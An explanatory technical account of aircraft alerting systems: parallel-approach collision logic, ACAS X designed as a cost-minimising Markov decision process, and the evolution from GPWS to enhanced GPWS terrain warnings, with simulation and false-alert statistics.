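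The logic missed its safety target of 0.001 collisions per alert. Of about 2,900 alerts, 12 ended in a collision, a rate of 0.0041. All 12 were induced collisions during gentle blunders: ten when the intruder changed heading by 10° and two when it banked by 5°. In three-quarters of the collisions, the intruder had already crossed the other aircraft's path when the alert came, so the escape manoeuvre turned the threatened aircraft towards the intruder. Carpenter and Kuchar suggest suppressing alerts after such a crossing or reversing the turn, though a reversed turn would send the aircraft towards the other stream of traffic.

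Closer runways brought more unnecessary alerts:

| Runway spacing | Unnecessary alerts | Necessary and successful alerts | Induced collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 ft | 2.3% | 3.2% | 0 |
| 2,500 ft | 3.0% | 3.2% | 0.04% |
| 1,700 ft | 4.7% | 3.8% | 0.04% |

Most of the increase with runways 1,700 ft apart came from aircraft that drifted about 1,000 ft off their path and then corrected. This drift left them well clear of the other aircraft when the runways were farther apart, but at 1,700 ft it brought them within 700 ft of the other path, leaving little time to determine whether they would turn back.

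A further test shows why the success rate of alerts can mislead if read alone. Carpenter and Kuchar ran over a million landings with the aircraft at different heights. Unnecessary alerts fell from 5.8% to 3.1% of landings when the system alerted only if the aircraft would be close vertically should the threatened one continue its approach. The number of collisions hardly changed, but the share of alerts that ended in a collision rose from 0.35% to 0.60% because there were fewer harmless alerts. The improved system therefore looks worse by success rate, and its point on Kuchar's graph would be slightly lower but much further to the left.

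### Moving the whole curve

Changing the threshold only selects a different point on this curve, as it does on an ROC curve. The designer can move the curve itself only by improving the prediction, the response to the alert or the escape maneuver.

Suppose the alerting system in the head-on encounter uses the MIT rule and alerts when the chance of success falls to 99.9%. If the crew needs ten seconds to respond, the alert has to come 25 seconds before the aircraft pass, and 26% of such alerts are unnecessary. If the crew needs only five seconds, the alert can wait until 18 seconds before, and 19% are unnecessary. If better information then halves the uncertainty about the other aircraft's height, the alert can wait until 13 seconds before, and only about 0.2% are unnecessary. Better prediction helps here because it makes the danger clearer at any given moment and also makes it safe to wait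 longer.

More sensor data can improve prediction. A computer can project only a straight path from an aircraft's position and speed, but a measurement of bank angle also reveals a turn. Both AILS and the MIT logic therefore rely on data that aircraft broadcast, which radar alone does not supply.

Response times also vary from person to person, so a designer cannot plan only for the average. Hansman's lecture slides include a distribution of drivers' response times that peaks at 1.07 seconds but has a long tail. With that distribution, an alert one second before the driver must brake would succeed about 27% of the time. Two seconds would raise this to 78%, and four seconds to 99%.

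The choice of escape manoeuvre can matter more than the response time. Winder and Kuchar (2000), in *Performance Evaluation of Evasion Maneuvers for Parallel Approach Collision Avoidance*, tested AILS with the usual climbing turn and with a straight climb, which is simpler for pilots and resembles an ordinary aborted landing. In an ideal case, with an alert at the instant a 30° blunder began, both manoeuvres avoided a collision. The straight climb kept the aircraft about 700 ft apart and the climbing turn nearly 2,500 ft. But across the simulated blunders on runways 2,500 ft apart, with NASA's settings and a two-second response, the straight climb resulted in a collision in 0.5% of cases and the climbing turn in 0.013%.

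Winder and Kuchar then plotted system operating characteristic curves, averaging over many encounters and using a different alert time for each point. The curve for the straight climb stayed near the diagonal at every setting, so no threshold could have made that maneuver much better than having no alerts. When the response time rose to 11 seconds, nearly all of that curve fell below the diagonal. The curve for the climbing turn also dropped but still showed a benefit. These results depend on a set of invented blunders that they treated as equally likely, although a difference this large would probably remain with a different mix of blunders.

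Having several escape manoeuvres available can also help, depending on how the system uses them. Carpenter and Kuchar tried a version with three manoeuvres that alerted only when the last of them was about to become unsafe. It had three collisions, compared with 12 for the original, and almost the same number of unnecessary alerts. A more cautious version alerted as soon as any of the three became unsafe. It had four collisions, more than twice as many unnecessary alerts, and alerts during normal approaches. The collision counts are too small to rank the two versions on safety, but the extra caution had no visible benefit.

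### What waiting would reveal

Kuchar's curve compares alerting now with never alerting. In practice, a system that doesn't alert now can still alert a second later, with more evidence. The MIT logic waits while the escape is safe enough, but its rule ignores how much more evidence is about to arrive.

In 1,000 hypothetical encounters, an aircraft has drifted towards its neighbor. Half of the drifting aircraft will straighten out and half will collide without an alert. An alert now would fail in one case in 1,000, so the MIT rule requires it. The result is one collision and 500 unnecessary alerts. Two seconds later, the aircraft's bank angle will show which ones are turning back, but an alert will then fail in one case in 500. If the system waits and alerts only in the 500 dangerous cases, there is still one collision but no unnecessary alerts. The MIT rule does not allow this better plan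 because the risk at the later moment, 0.002, is above its limit.

The calculation makes a similar error about the escape by assuming that the crew will complete a fixed manoeuvre. A system such as TCAS can change its instruction if the other aircraft does something unexpected, so the calculation overestimates the danger of the escape and may trigger the alert earlier than necessary. To correct both errors, Winder and Kuchar proposed in 2004 that the system compare alerting now with the best decisions it could still make later. ACAS X also takes this approach.

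## ACAS X: collision alerts computed from costs and probabilities

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is the planned successor to TCAS. Its version for airliners gives pilots the same vertical instructions as TCAS, but its designers used a computer to work out when to give them, rather than writing the rules themselves. They specified how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome would be, and the computer found the decisions with the lowest expected cost.

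*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) explains why the designers gave up on hand-written rules. TCAS has many such rules, closely tied to its sensors and the traffic it was built for, and engineers find them very hard to modify. Version 7.1 made only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate. The FAA began formal research on a replacement in 2009.

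### An encounter as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process describes a series of decisions whose results are partly random. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the costs. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant about the past.

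For vertical instructions, Katz and colleagues list five state variables: the height difference between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The last one stands in for all the horizontal distances, speeds and headings. The designers keep the list short because every new variable multiplies the number of states. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes an early version with 2.14 million states. Adding a variable with 21 possible values would have raised that to 45 million.

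The actions are to stay silent or to give one of the advisories. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) gives the equations for the probabilities in an early version. In this model, the vertical speed of the other aircraft (the intruder) changes every second by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 180 ft per minute. A pilot told to climb or descend has a one in six chance each second of starting to do so. TCAS assumes the pilot always responds after five seconds, whereas this model also allows for pilots who respond at once, very late or never.

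A near mid-air collision has a very high cost. Starting an alert, strengthening it to require a faster climb or descent, and reversing its direction each have a much smaller cost. Ending an alert has a small reward, which discourages needlessly long alerts.

The best action in each state is the one with the lowest total of present and future costs:

expected cost of a state = minimum over actions of [cost now + Σ (probability of next state × expected cost of next state)]

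The right-hand side depends on the costs of later states, so the computer starts at the moment the aircraft pass, when the costs are known, and works backwards. This method, called dynamic programming, took about ten minutes on a desktop computer in 2012, according to Kochenderfer and colleagues, and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system only has to look up the costs in the table, once a second.

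### Working backwards from the moment of passing

A much smaller example shows how a threshold emerges. Suppose height is divided into 125 ft bands and the system makes a decision every five seconds. In each step, the intruder has a probability of one half of staying in its band, one quarter of moving up one band, and one quarter of moving down one band. The aircraft collide if they are in the same band when they pass.

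A collision costs 1,000 units and an alert costs 100. An alert is an instruction to the crew to move away from the intruder. The crew takes five seconds to respond and then moves the aircraft one band every five seconds, which is 1,500 ft per minute. For simplicity, the system can't change an instruction after giving it.

An alert five seconds before the aircraft pass is too late to have any effect and only adds 100 units of cost. The expected cost of waiting is 500 if the aircraft are level with each other, because half of those cases end in a collision. It is 250 if they are one band apart and zero if they are farther apart.

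Suppose the intruder is one band above ten seconds before passing. If the system waits, the intruder may come level (a cost of 500), stay one band away (250) or move farther away (0). The expected cost is ¼ × 500 + ½ × 250 + ¼ × 0 = 250. If the system tells the crew to descend, the aircraft collide only if the intruder moves down in both steps, which has a probability of 1/16. The expected cost is 100 + 1,000/16, or about 163, so the alert is the better choice. The calculation for 15 seconds before passing uses this lower cost, and the same method is repeated for each earlier step.

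| Seconds before passing | Level: wait / alert | One band apart: wait / alert | Two bands apart: wait / alert | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 / 600 | 250 / 350 | 0 / 100 | Stay silent |
| 10 | 375 / 350 | 250 / 163 | 63 / 100 | Alert within one band |
| 15 | 256 / 194 | 184 / 116 | 72 / 100 | Alert within one band |
| 20 | 155 / 131 | 124 / 104 | 69 / 100 | Alert within one band |
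| 25 | 118 / 110 | 102 / 101 | 67 / 100 | Alert within one band |
| 30 | 105 / 103 | 95 / 100 | 66 / 100 | Alert only if level |
| 35 | 99 / 101 | 90 / 100 | 65 / 100 | Stay silent |

The costs and probabilities determine that alerts begin 30 seconds before passing and occur only within one band. Nobody chose these limits directly, and they move when the costs or probabilities change. If an alert cost 50 units, the system would also alert at two bands ten seconds before passing, because waiting there costs 63. If an alert cost 200, it would give no alerts at ten seconds.

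The cost of waiting is low in the early rows because the system can still alert later. Thirty seconds before passing, with the aircraft two bands apart, 12% of encounters would end in a collision without an alert, so never alerting would cost 121 units. A rule that compared this with the 100 units for alerting now would alert. But waiting costs only 66 units, because a later alert can deal with most of the encounters that become dangerous. For level aircraft, the rule that ignores later alerts would start alerting about two and a half minutes before passing.

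### Two gaps in the alerting region

A plot of the best action for each height difference and time to passing shows an alert region with two notches. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain both in their 2012 article. One is just before the aircraft pass, where the system gives no alert even though a collision is likely, because no response can help by then, as in the five-second row of the table. If the model includes some chance of an immediate response, an alert can be worthwhile closer to the moment of passing, and this notch shrinks.

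Von Essen and Giannakopoulou are less comfortable with this silence. In the version they studied, the silent zone began about 12 seconds before passing for two aircraft in level flight less than 100 ft apart in height, even though some simulated pilots responded at once. They attribute the silence to the choice of costs and point out that a pilot could take it to mean that there is no conflict. The costs do seem wrong for this situation, because an alert has the same cost in an emergency as on a routine flight, although interrupting the crew matters far less when they are about to collide. The situation is rare, however, with at most a 0.3% probability of getting into it from any starting state.

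The other notch is earlier, when the aircraft are almost level with each other. ACAS X waits there because the intruder may end up above or below, and an instruction given then could send the crew the wrong way. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS doesn't wait in this way.

The small example lacks this notch because waiting reveals too little about where a level intruder will go. Suppose instead that, 20 seconds before passing, a level intruder is certain to move one band up or down in the next five seconds. If the system tells the crew to descend now, the intruder goes the same way half the time, and 4.7% of encounters end in a collision. If it waits five seconds and then sends the crew away from the intruder, only 1.6% do. Both plans give exactly one alert per encounter, so waiting prevents two-thirds of the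 collisions without adding alerts. The system should still alert at 20 seconds if the intruder is already one band above or below, as in the table, so the alerting region has a notch in the middle.

### Uncertain positions and costs added in flight

The table gives the costs for exact positions and speeds, but the sensors provide only estimates. TCAS uses a single best estimate. ACAS X keeps a set of possible states with a probability for each, and averages the table's costs weighted by these probabilities.

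This can change the decision. In the small example, suppose that ten seconds before passing, the intruder has a 60% probability of being two bands above and a 40% probability of being one band above. The best single estimate is two bands, where waiting has the lower cost in the table. But the weighted cost is about 138 for waiting (0.6 × 63 + 0.4 × 250) and about 125 for an instruction to descend (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 163), so the system should alert.

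Uncertainty can also make it better to stay silent. If the intruder is equally likely to be one band above or one band below, an instruction in either direction has an average cost of 319, because it may send the crew towards the intruder, compared with 250 for waiting. The system should therefore stay silent, although it would alert if it knew which position was right.

The averaging method assumes that all uncertainty about the current state will disappear by the next decision. Kochenderfer and colleagues acknowledge in the 2010 report that the method tends to fail when an action is a way of gathering information. They consider it acceptable here because an alert hardly affects how well the sensors measure the intruder's position.

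ACAS X then adds costs for factors that the table leaves out. Katz and colleagues give the examples of discouraging descents close to the ground and coordinating two aircraft that both have a collision avoidance system. The system on the aircraft with the lower transponder address selects its instruction first and sends a message such as "do not climb" to the other aircraft. The other aircraft's system then adds a large cost to every instruction that conflicts with the message. If there are several intruders, ACAS X looks up the costs for each one separately and picks the action whose highest cost for any intruder is lowest.

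### Compared with thresholds that ignore later decisions

Winder and Kuchar (2004) measured the value of planning for later decisions. In their simulations, an intruder descends towards an aircraft at 2,500 ft per minute. It has a 75% chance of leveling off 1,000 ft above the aircraft and a 25% chance of continuing down towards a collision. The system can't tell at first which will happen, but the intruder's path gradually reveals it. Winder and Kuchar weighted a collision 11 times as heavily as an alert.

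One comparison tested a policy from a Markov decision process against a threshold policy based on the choice between alerting now and never alerting. The 25% risk of collision triggered an immediate alert under the threshold policy. In 10,000 encounters where the intruder leveled off safely, the threshold policy gave 10,000 needless alerts and the Markov policy gave none. The threshold policy was slightly safer, with no collisions in 10,000 alerts compared with seven for the Markov policy.

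Winder and Kuchar then made the threshold stricter until it produced the same share of unnecessary alerts as the Markov policy. About 2% of its alerts then ended in a collision, roughly 20 times the Markov policy's rate. They also tested one rule that set a minimum probability that an alert would succeed and another that set a maximum probability that it would be unnecessary. Neither rule matched the Markov policy's combination of safety and few unnecessary alerts.

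The comparison favors the Markov policy in one respect, because the simulated intruders behaved exactly as the policy's model assumed. Kochenderfer and colleagues proved in a 2010 report that if intruders behave this way and the grid of states is fine enough, no other policy can have fewer collisions with the same number of alerts. In their simulations, simpler threshold rules sometimes beat the computed policy. They attribute this mainly to the coarse grid.

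### From fewer alerts to acceptable ones

The first comparison with TCAS showed that a policy that is best in its own model can fall well short in a more realistic one. Kochenderfer and colleagues simulated 500,000 close encounters for the 2010 report. The new logic alerted in 13% of them and TCAS in 51%, but the new logic left more collision risk. Its risk ratio, the share of near mid-air collision risk that remains with the system, was 0.136, compared with 0.055 for TCAS.

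They trace the gap to several simplifications in the model, which covered only vertical motion, ignored sensor errors and did not allow the system to change an instruction. In one encounter, the logic issued an instruction to descend below a climbing intruder, which then leveled off in the aircraft's path. TCAS also first issued an instruction to descend, but it revised the instruction and avoided the collision.

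By 2012, the designers had corrected much of this. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that year that ACAS X had a risk ratio of 0.048, compared with 0.090 for TCAS, and gave 40% fewer alerts overall. But they also reported 38% more alerts during approaches to parallel runways, although their counts (10,363 compared with 7,580) give about 37%. The model did not represent parallel approaches explicitly, because they are risky only if someone makes a mistake. It therefore treated two aircraft descending side by side like any other two aircraft that might drift together.

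Holland and colleagues report that the team next produced nine versions of the logic in fifteen months. All nine were substantially safer than TCAS in simulation, but pilots would have found some of the early ones hard to accept. In one encounter, the first version reversed its instruction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict.

| Type of alert | First version, compared with TCAS | Ninth version, compared with TCAS |
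|---|---|---|
| Reversals | Nearly five times as many | 68% fewer |
| Instructions to cross the intruder's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | More | 28% fewer |

To reduce reversals, the designers raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of a second one infinite. To reduce disruptive alerts, they raised the general cost of alerting and added a cost that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the speed the alert required. After these changes, the system often issued instructions to level off, which many crews intended to do anyway, in situations where it had previously issued instructions to climb or descend.

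The ninth version had a risk ratio of 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. Induced near mid-air collisions, which would not have happened without the system, accounted for 0.81 percentage points of the ratio, compared with 1.62 for TCAS.

The paper gives the fall in alerts of all kinds as 59% in its abstract and summary table, but as 50% in its main text. Alerts fell especially sharply for aircraft separated by 500 ft vertically, which cause most TCAS advisories in the US. If both aircraft are in level flight exactly 500 ft apart, TCAS always alerts and the new logic does not. Alerts fell by 67% in the recorded encounters of this type, where heights and sensor readings vary.

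ACAS X did worse than TCAS on one measure, strengthening its instructions 6% more often. This is because it starts with the mildest instruction that seems safe and issues a stronger one if the aircraft keep getting closer. TCAS often orders a climb or descent and then relaxes it. It did this more than 9,200 times in the simulations, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

### Where the value judgement went

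The cost formula in the first section requires someone to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. ACAS X also assigns an explicit cost to each outcome, but Kochenderfer and colleagues suggested in 2010 that people may find it hard to think in relative costs, and that designers could instead choose the alert cost that produces the level of safety they want.

The tuning worked in much the same way. The team set the costs, computed a table, simulated it and compared the results with TCAS. Experts looked at the statistics and at hundreds of individual encounters, ranked the problems, and changed the costs that seemed to cause them. They settled on cost weights that produced behavior they could accept.

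The final weights are therefore poor evidence of how bad anyone thinks a collision or an alert is. For example, an infinite cost for a second reversal would, taken literally, mean that reversing twice is worse than any number of collisions. The designers meant to prohibit a second reversal, and an infinite cost was a convenient way to do that.

According to Holland and colleagues, ACAS X also had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure, although the final version still strengthened its instructions more often. Its designers did not have to decide how many needless alerts are worth accepting to prevent one collision, because the new system could reduce both. But the requirement made the balance chosen by the designers of TCAS the minimum standard for the new system. Once no further change can both improve safety and reduce the number of alerts, somebody will have to choose between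 them.

Katz and colleagues describe ways to make that choice more systematic. Regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations may want different balances, and researchers can infer each group's preferences by asking it to choose between possible results. Explicit costs still have a practical advantage over hand-written rules, because a designer can change one number and recompute every decision in the table, while changing one TCAS rule may create a conflict with another.

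### How much depends on the encounter model

A computed policy and much of the evidence for its safety depend on how good the underlying model is. TCAS had a risk ratio of 5.5% in the 2010 report, 9.0% in the 2012 article and 3.6% in the 2013 paper. The simulated encounters and assumptions presumably differed, since the software can't account for so large a change. The ratios are useful for comparing two systems within one study, but they are weak evidence of the risk in real traffic.

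The alert counts are more realistic because they come mainly from replays of the recorded encounters described earlier. But TCAS had alerted in all of those encounters. If ACAS X alerts where TCAS would not have, the replays will miss most of those alerts, so the true fall in alerts may be smaller than 50% or 59%. The team also used these encounters to guide the tuning, and a system usually does somewhat better on cases used in its design than on new ones.

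Von Essen and Giannakopoulou, working at NASA, used software that calculated the probability of specified failures from every starting state of the model, including failures too rare to find by simulating a sample of encounters. In the early version they examined, the highest probability of a near mid-air collision from any starting state was about seven in 10,000. If the pilot always obeyed at once, it fell to about two in 100 million. Slow or missing responses therefore accounted for nearly all of the remaining risk in the model.

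They also found a fault that the costs did not prevent. In one sequence, the system issued an instruction to climb, withdrew it after two seconds, and soon afterwards issued an instruction to descend. A direct change from climb to descend would have counted as a reversal, but this sequence did not because of the short silence in between. The calculation minimizes only the costs the designers wrote down, so it can produce behavior they would have penalized if they had thought of it.

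An exhaustive check like this covers every case in the model but can't show whether the model is right. Flight tests can reveal some of the model's errors. Katz and colleagues report two major development tests with 279 scripted encounters, which the team used to correct its simulations and learn what pilots thought of the alerts. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary US airspace then led to changes in the traffic alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft. Neither the tests nor the evaluation could measure the collision rate directly, because near mid-air collisions are far too rare.

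### Variants and adoption

The designers can adapt the system to another type of aircraft by changing the model, the available instructions and the costs. ACAS Xa is the general version for large aircraft, and ACAS Xo adds special handling for operations such as parallel approaches. A crew using Xo can select the aircraft approaching the neighboring runway, and the system then applies a separate table to that aircraft while Xa still handles all the others. This addresses the excess alerts of the 2012 version by giving the system information about the crew's intentions that its sensors could not detect.

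ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and ACAS sXu is for small ones. Many of these aircraft can't climb as fast as an airliner, so both versions can also give instructions to turn. ACAS Xr is for helicopters and similar aircraft. Katz and colleagues see a particular need for it after the January 2025 collision between a regional jet and a US Army helicopter over Washington, D.C., in which TCAS worked as intended.

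Adoption has been slow. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015) projected international standards for ACAS Xa in 2018, followed by installation in more than 30,000 aircraft. By October 2025, when Katz and colleagues completed their review, the standards existed and the FAA had issued the technical order that manufacturers need to build ACAS Xa and Xo units. But regulators still required TCAS, and Katz and colleagues expect it to remain in use well after ACAS X arrives. The two systems therefore have to work together, which is why ACAS Xa keeps TCAS's instructions and coordination messages and changes only how the system decides when to use them.

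## Terrain warnings: from GPWS to enhanced GPWS

Terrain warning systems improved mainly by adding a new source of evidence, a map of the ground ahead, whereas ACAS X improved on TCAS mainly by making better use of the available measurements. With the map, designers raised discriminability (d′), which is how far apart the evidence places dangerous and harmless situations, instead of moving a threshold.

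The danger is controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew unintentionally flies a fully working airplane into the ground, water or an obstacle. Such accidents killed more than 9,000 people between the start of commercial jet flights and the mid-1990s, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain Education and Training Aid*.

### A sensor that points straight down

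In the early 1970s, Scandinavian Airlines proposed a device to warn crews of approaching ground, and the company Sundstrand built it from instruments that airliners already carried. The main sensor of this Ground Proximity Warning System (GPWS) was the radio altimeter, which measures height by timing a radio echo off the ground. A computer combined the height with other readings and warned the crew when the combination fell inside a danger region, called an envelope. The FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems (GPWS)* (1974) specified four envelopes and mentioned a fifth that some airlines had added.

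| Mode | What triggers the warning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The airplane is sinking too fast for its height |
| 2 | The gap between the airplane and the ground is closing too fast for its height |
| 3 | The airplane loses height after take-off or an aborted landing, before reaching 700 ft |
| 4 | The airplane is below 500 ft without its landing gear and flaps set for landing |
| 5 (optional) | The airplane is too far below the glide slope, a radio beam that marks the descent to the runway |

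Mode 2 is meant for mountains, but no choice of envelope can make it warn before the ground beneath the airplane starts to rise. Suppose an airplane flies level at 200 knots (338 feet per second), 2,000 ft above a plain, toward a mountainside that rises one foot for every two feet of distance. The airplane will hit the mountainside 4,000 ft beyond the foot of the slope. The radio altimeter reads a steady 2,000 ft until the airplane crosses the foot, so the earliest possible warning comes about 12 seconds before impact.

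If the mountain were instead a ridge with the same slope but only 1,000 ft high, the airplane would clear it by 1,000 ft, a margin controllers also use when they direct aircraft over high ground. For the first six seconds above the slope, the altimeter gives the same readings in both cases. An envelope wide enough to produce a warning in those six seconds will also produce one over the harmless ridge. An envelope narrow enough to avoid that false alarm gives no warning until six seconds before the airplane hits the mountain. AOPA's *GPWS, Meet GPS*, an article from a US pilots' association, puts the average reaction time to a GPWS warning at about 5.5 seconds, which would leave less than half a second to climb.

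During the first six seconds, the mountain and the ridge cannot be told apart (d′ = 0), so any threshold will produce either a needless warning for the ridge or a late one for the mountain.

### Many false warnings and far fewer accidents

The FAA was skeptical of GPWS at first. In early 1974 it stated that existing instruments and procedures kept aircraft safely above terrain if crews followed them. Late that year, a Boeing 727 approaching Dulles Airport near Washington struck a hill 50 ft below the crest, killing more than 90 people. The FAA then required GPWS on large turbine-powered airliners after December 1, 1975.

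The rush to meet this deadline hurt reliability. The first model, Mark I, gave a "pull up" warning about once every 750 flights. For a pilot who makes 500 flights a year, that is one every 18 months. The Flight Safety Foundation cites a survey from soon after the mandate in which 83% of pilots had concerns about false or nuisance alerts. They worried about hitting another aircraft during a needless climb and about ignoring a true warning because they no longer believed the system.

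Accidents still fell sharply. The Flight Safety Foundation reports eight a year in the US before the mandate and, in different passages, one every two years or one every five years afterwards. GPWS doesn't account for the whole drop, because airports and controllers also gained better radar, landing aids and a ground-based altitude warning in this period. But US regional airlines, which did not have to install GPWS until later, continued to lose about three airplanes a year in such accidents. By the mid-1990s, less than 5% of the world's commercial fleet lacked GPWS, but these airplanes had nearly half of the accidents. That implies an accident rate per airplane roughly 19 times that of the rest of the fleet, although their operators probably also differed in training and in the airports they used.

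Loomis and Porter (1982), in *The performance of warning systems in avoiding controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) accidents*, examined accident data and reports to a US aviation safety database. They concluded that GPWS and the ground-based warning had greatly reduced accidents. They found no evidence that the continuing false and nuisance alarms had caused an accident. They considered persistent alarms and suitable triggering criteria basic to the systems' success.

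There were still signs of a cry wolf effect. The Flight Safety Foundation attributes many later accidents to crews who did not respond properly to a valid warning, and believes that distrust from the early years still influenced them two decades later. *Flight simulator evaluation of the safety benefits of terrain awareness* (de Muynck and Khatwa, 1999) describes a test in which ten airline crews received a false GPWS alert as they approached Innsbruck in cloud. The procedures required an immediate climb, but three crews continued their descent because the airplane seemed to be on the correct path. They were right, but crews who fly into mountains usually also believe they are on a safe path.

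Engineers improved GPWS without changing its basic sensor. Later models used airspeed and other measurements to adjust the envelopes, and pull-up warnings fell to one in 5,000 flights for short-haul airlines and one in 7,000 for long-haul airlines. Warnings also came earlier. In 1989 a Boeing 707 flew into a mountain in the Azores at about 200 knots, and its Mark I GPWS gave a warning only 6.5 seconds, or 2,200 ft, before impact. The Flight Safety Foundation calculates that a newer model would have given the warning 27.5 seconds, or 9,300 ft, before impact. But no model could measure the ground ahead of the airplane.

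### Adding a map

In the 1990s AlliedSignal, the successor to Sundstrand and now part of Honeywell, developed the Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS). It keeps the old modes and adds a look-ahead function, which works in four steps:

1. The system obtains the airplane's latitude, longitude and altitude, preferably directly from a GPS receiver. It can combine GPS altitude with air pressure, radio altitude and the mapped height of the ground, which reduces errors from a wrongly set altimeter or extreme temperatures.
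2. It finds this position in a worldwide database of terrain, obstacles and runways.
3. It uses the airplane's speed and direction of flight to calculate two envelopes in the space ahead, one for cautions and one for warnings.
4. If terrain or an obstacle in the database extends into an envelope, the system alerts the crew. A voice says "Caution, terrain" about 60 seconds before the predicted impact, and "Terrain, terrain, pull up" about 30 seconds before it.

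Landing is difficult for this design because a landing airplane must fly towards the ground. The system therefore reduces the clearance it requires as the airplane nears a runway in the database. A separate clearance floor, which rises with distance from the runway, triggers an alert if the airplane descends too early. This alert works even with the gear and flaps set for landing, when the older GPWS could miss a steady descent into the ground short of the runway.

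In the example of the mountain and the ridge, the two systems compare as follows.

| Alert | Time before hitting the mountain | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| EGPWS caution | 60 s | 20,300 ft |
| EGPWS warning | 30 s | 10,100 ft |
| Earliest possible GPWS warning, which also sounds over the ridge | 12 s | 4,000 ft |
| Earliest GPWS warning that spares the ridge | 6 s | 2,000 ft |

With the map, the system can distinguish the mountain from the ridge before the airplane reaches either. While the airplane is still over flat ground, the map already shows that the ridge is 1,000 ft below the flight path.

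A test pilot demonstrated the difference to a journalist from AOPA's magazine by flying a small turboprop at a steep mountain in Washington State, aiming just above the ridge line. EGPWS gave its first alert a minute away from the mountain, at more than four miles. The pilot then switched off the enhanced functions and flew at the mountain again. The older system warned them about eight seconds away, which is roughly half a mile at the same speed. After a 5.5-second reaction, the crew would have had 2.5 seconds left with the old system and nearly 55 with the new one.

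False alerts also fell. *Indispensable Upgrades* (Bateman, 2008) reports fewer than one unwanted alert per 20,000 flights for airplanes with current software and a direct GPS connection. Bateman, a Honeywell engineer, won awards for developing both systems. At the reported rate, a pilot with 500 flights a year would have, on average, fewer than one unwanted alert in 40 years.

If each flight counts as one situation and almost all Mark I warnings were false, the false alarm rate fell from 1 in 750 to 1 in 20,000. On the standard bell curve, that moves the threshold from 3.0 to 3.9 standard deviations above the average for harmless situations. If the hit rate stayed the same, d′ rose by roughly 0.9. The gain was larger if the longer warning time also let crews escape more of the true dangers.

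Designers can then decide how to use the gain. A software version that Honeywell released in 2003 extended the look-ahead distance by 12.5%, which would have brought an earlier alert in a quarter of the accidents the company studied. It also restricted Mode 2 to heights below 950 ft, so that the mode would no longer sound when controllers directed an airplane 1,000 ft above terrain. In the mountain example, this restriction would delay the old mode's warning until 5.6 seconds before impact. The delay would be dangerous in an airplane with only the old system, but a crew with EGPWS would already have had a caution and a warning.

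The map also helps crews directly, because EGPWS can display it in the cockpit. In De Muynck and Khatwa's experiment, controllers directed crews towards rising ground. None of the ten runs with a terrain display became unsafe, compared with five of the ten without one. However, the researchers counted any terrain alert as unsafe, so the difference is less dramatic than it looks. In three of the five unsafe runs, the crew received a look-ahead caution and asked for a new route, as the designers intended. The pilots also knew the purpose of the experiment, so they expected terrain problems.

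### What sets off the unwanted alerts

EGPWS records the 20 seconds before and 10 seconds after each alert. *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019), published by the airlines' trade association IATA, reports Honeywell's analysis of these recordings from over 18 million flights between 1997 and 2012. The table covers alerts from the look-ahead function and the clearance floors around runways.

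| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Runway missing from the database | 44% |
| Position error in the flight management computer | 13% |
| Maneuvering close to terrain in visual flight | 12% |
| Altimeter set to read zero at the airport, without a correction from GPS altitude | 9% |
| Terrain data too coarse | 7% |
| Error in the terrain database | 5% |
| GPS anomaly | 3% |
| Error in the runway database | 3% |
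| Premature descent, or flight towards terrain or an obstacle | 2% |
| Altimeter error and other causes | 2% |

Only about one alert in 50 came from the danger the system was built to detect. The largest cause was runways missing from the database, which made a normal landing look like a descent into open ground. A runway was usually missing because the airline had not installed the latest database, which Honeywell updates every 56 days. Bateman wrote in 2008 that many airlines had never updated theirs.

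Without data and measurement errors, about 15 of every 100 alerts would remain, two of them genuine. The share of genuine alerts would rise from one in 50 to about one in seven. Most of the other 13 or so would be nuisance alerts in visual flight, when the crew can see the terrain.

The older modes had their own problems, which Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, describes:

- **Mode 1 (sink rate):** 89% of alerts came below 500 ft. Older Boeing 747s had an unusually high rate, probably because of a noisy vertical-speed signal close to the ground.
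- **Mode 2 (closure with the ground):** 98% of alerts came from airplanes that had old software, lacked GPS or did not use the combined altitude calculation.
- **Mode 3 (loss of height after take-off):** almost all alerts came while airplanes were flying circuits around an airport, as in training.
- **Mode 4 (gear and flaps):** 57% of alerts were false, mainly because of faulty radio altimeters or switches. Rushed approaches, in which the crew set the gear or flaps too late, caused many of the others.
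- **Mode 5 (glide slope):** 34% of alerts came below 100 ft, often because pilots deliberately flew under the beam just before landing. At a few airports, some newer Boeing 737s calculated the glide slope wrongly and gave alerts on a correct approach.

Outdated equipment also causes missed warnings, which the upgrades that reduce false alerts can prevent. In 2002 a Boeing 727 cargo airplane hit trees short of the runway at Tallahassee, Florida, without any warning from its GPWS. Bateman calculates that EGPWS with GPS and the 2003 software would have given a warning 20 seconds before impact, while an earlier version of EGPWS would have given none. In 2006 an airplane whose EGPWS had old software and no direct GPS connection struck power lines about 1,200 m short of a runway, also without a warning. With both upgrades, the crew would have had more than 30 seconds of warning.

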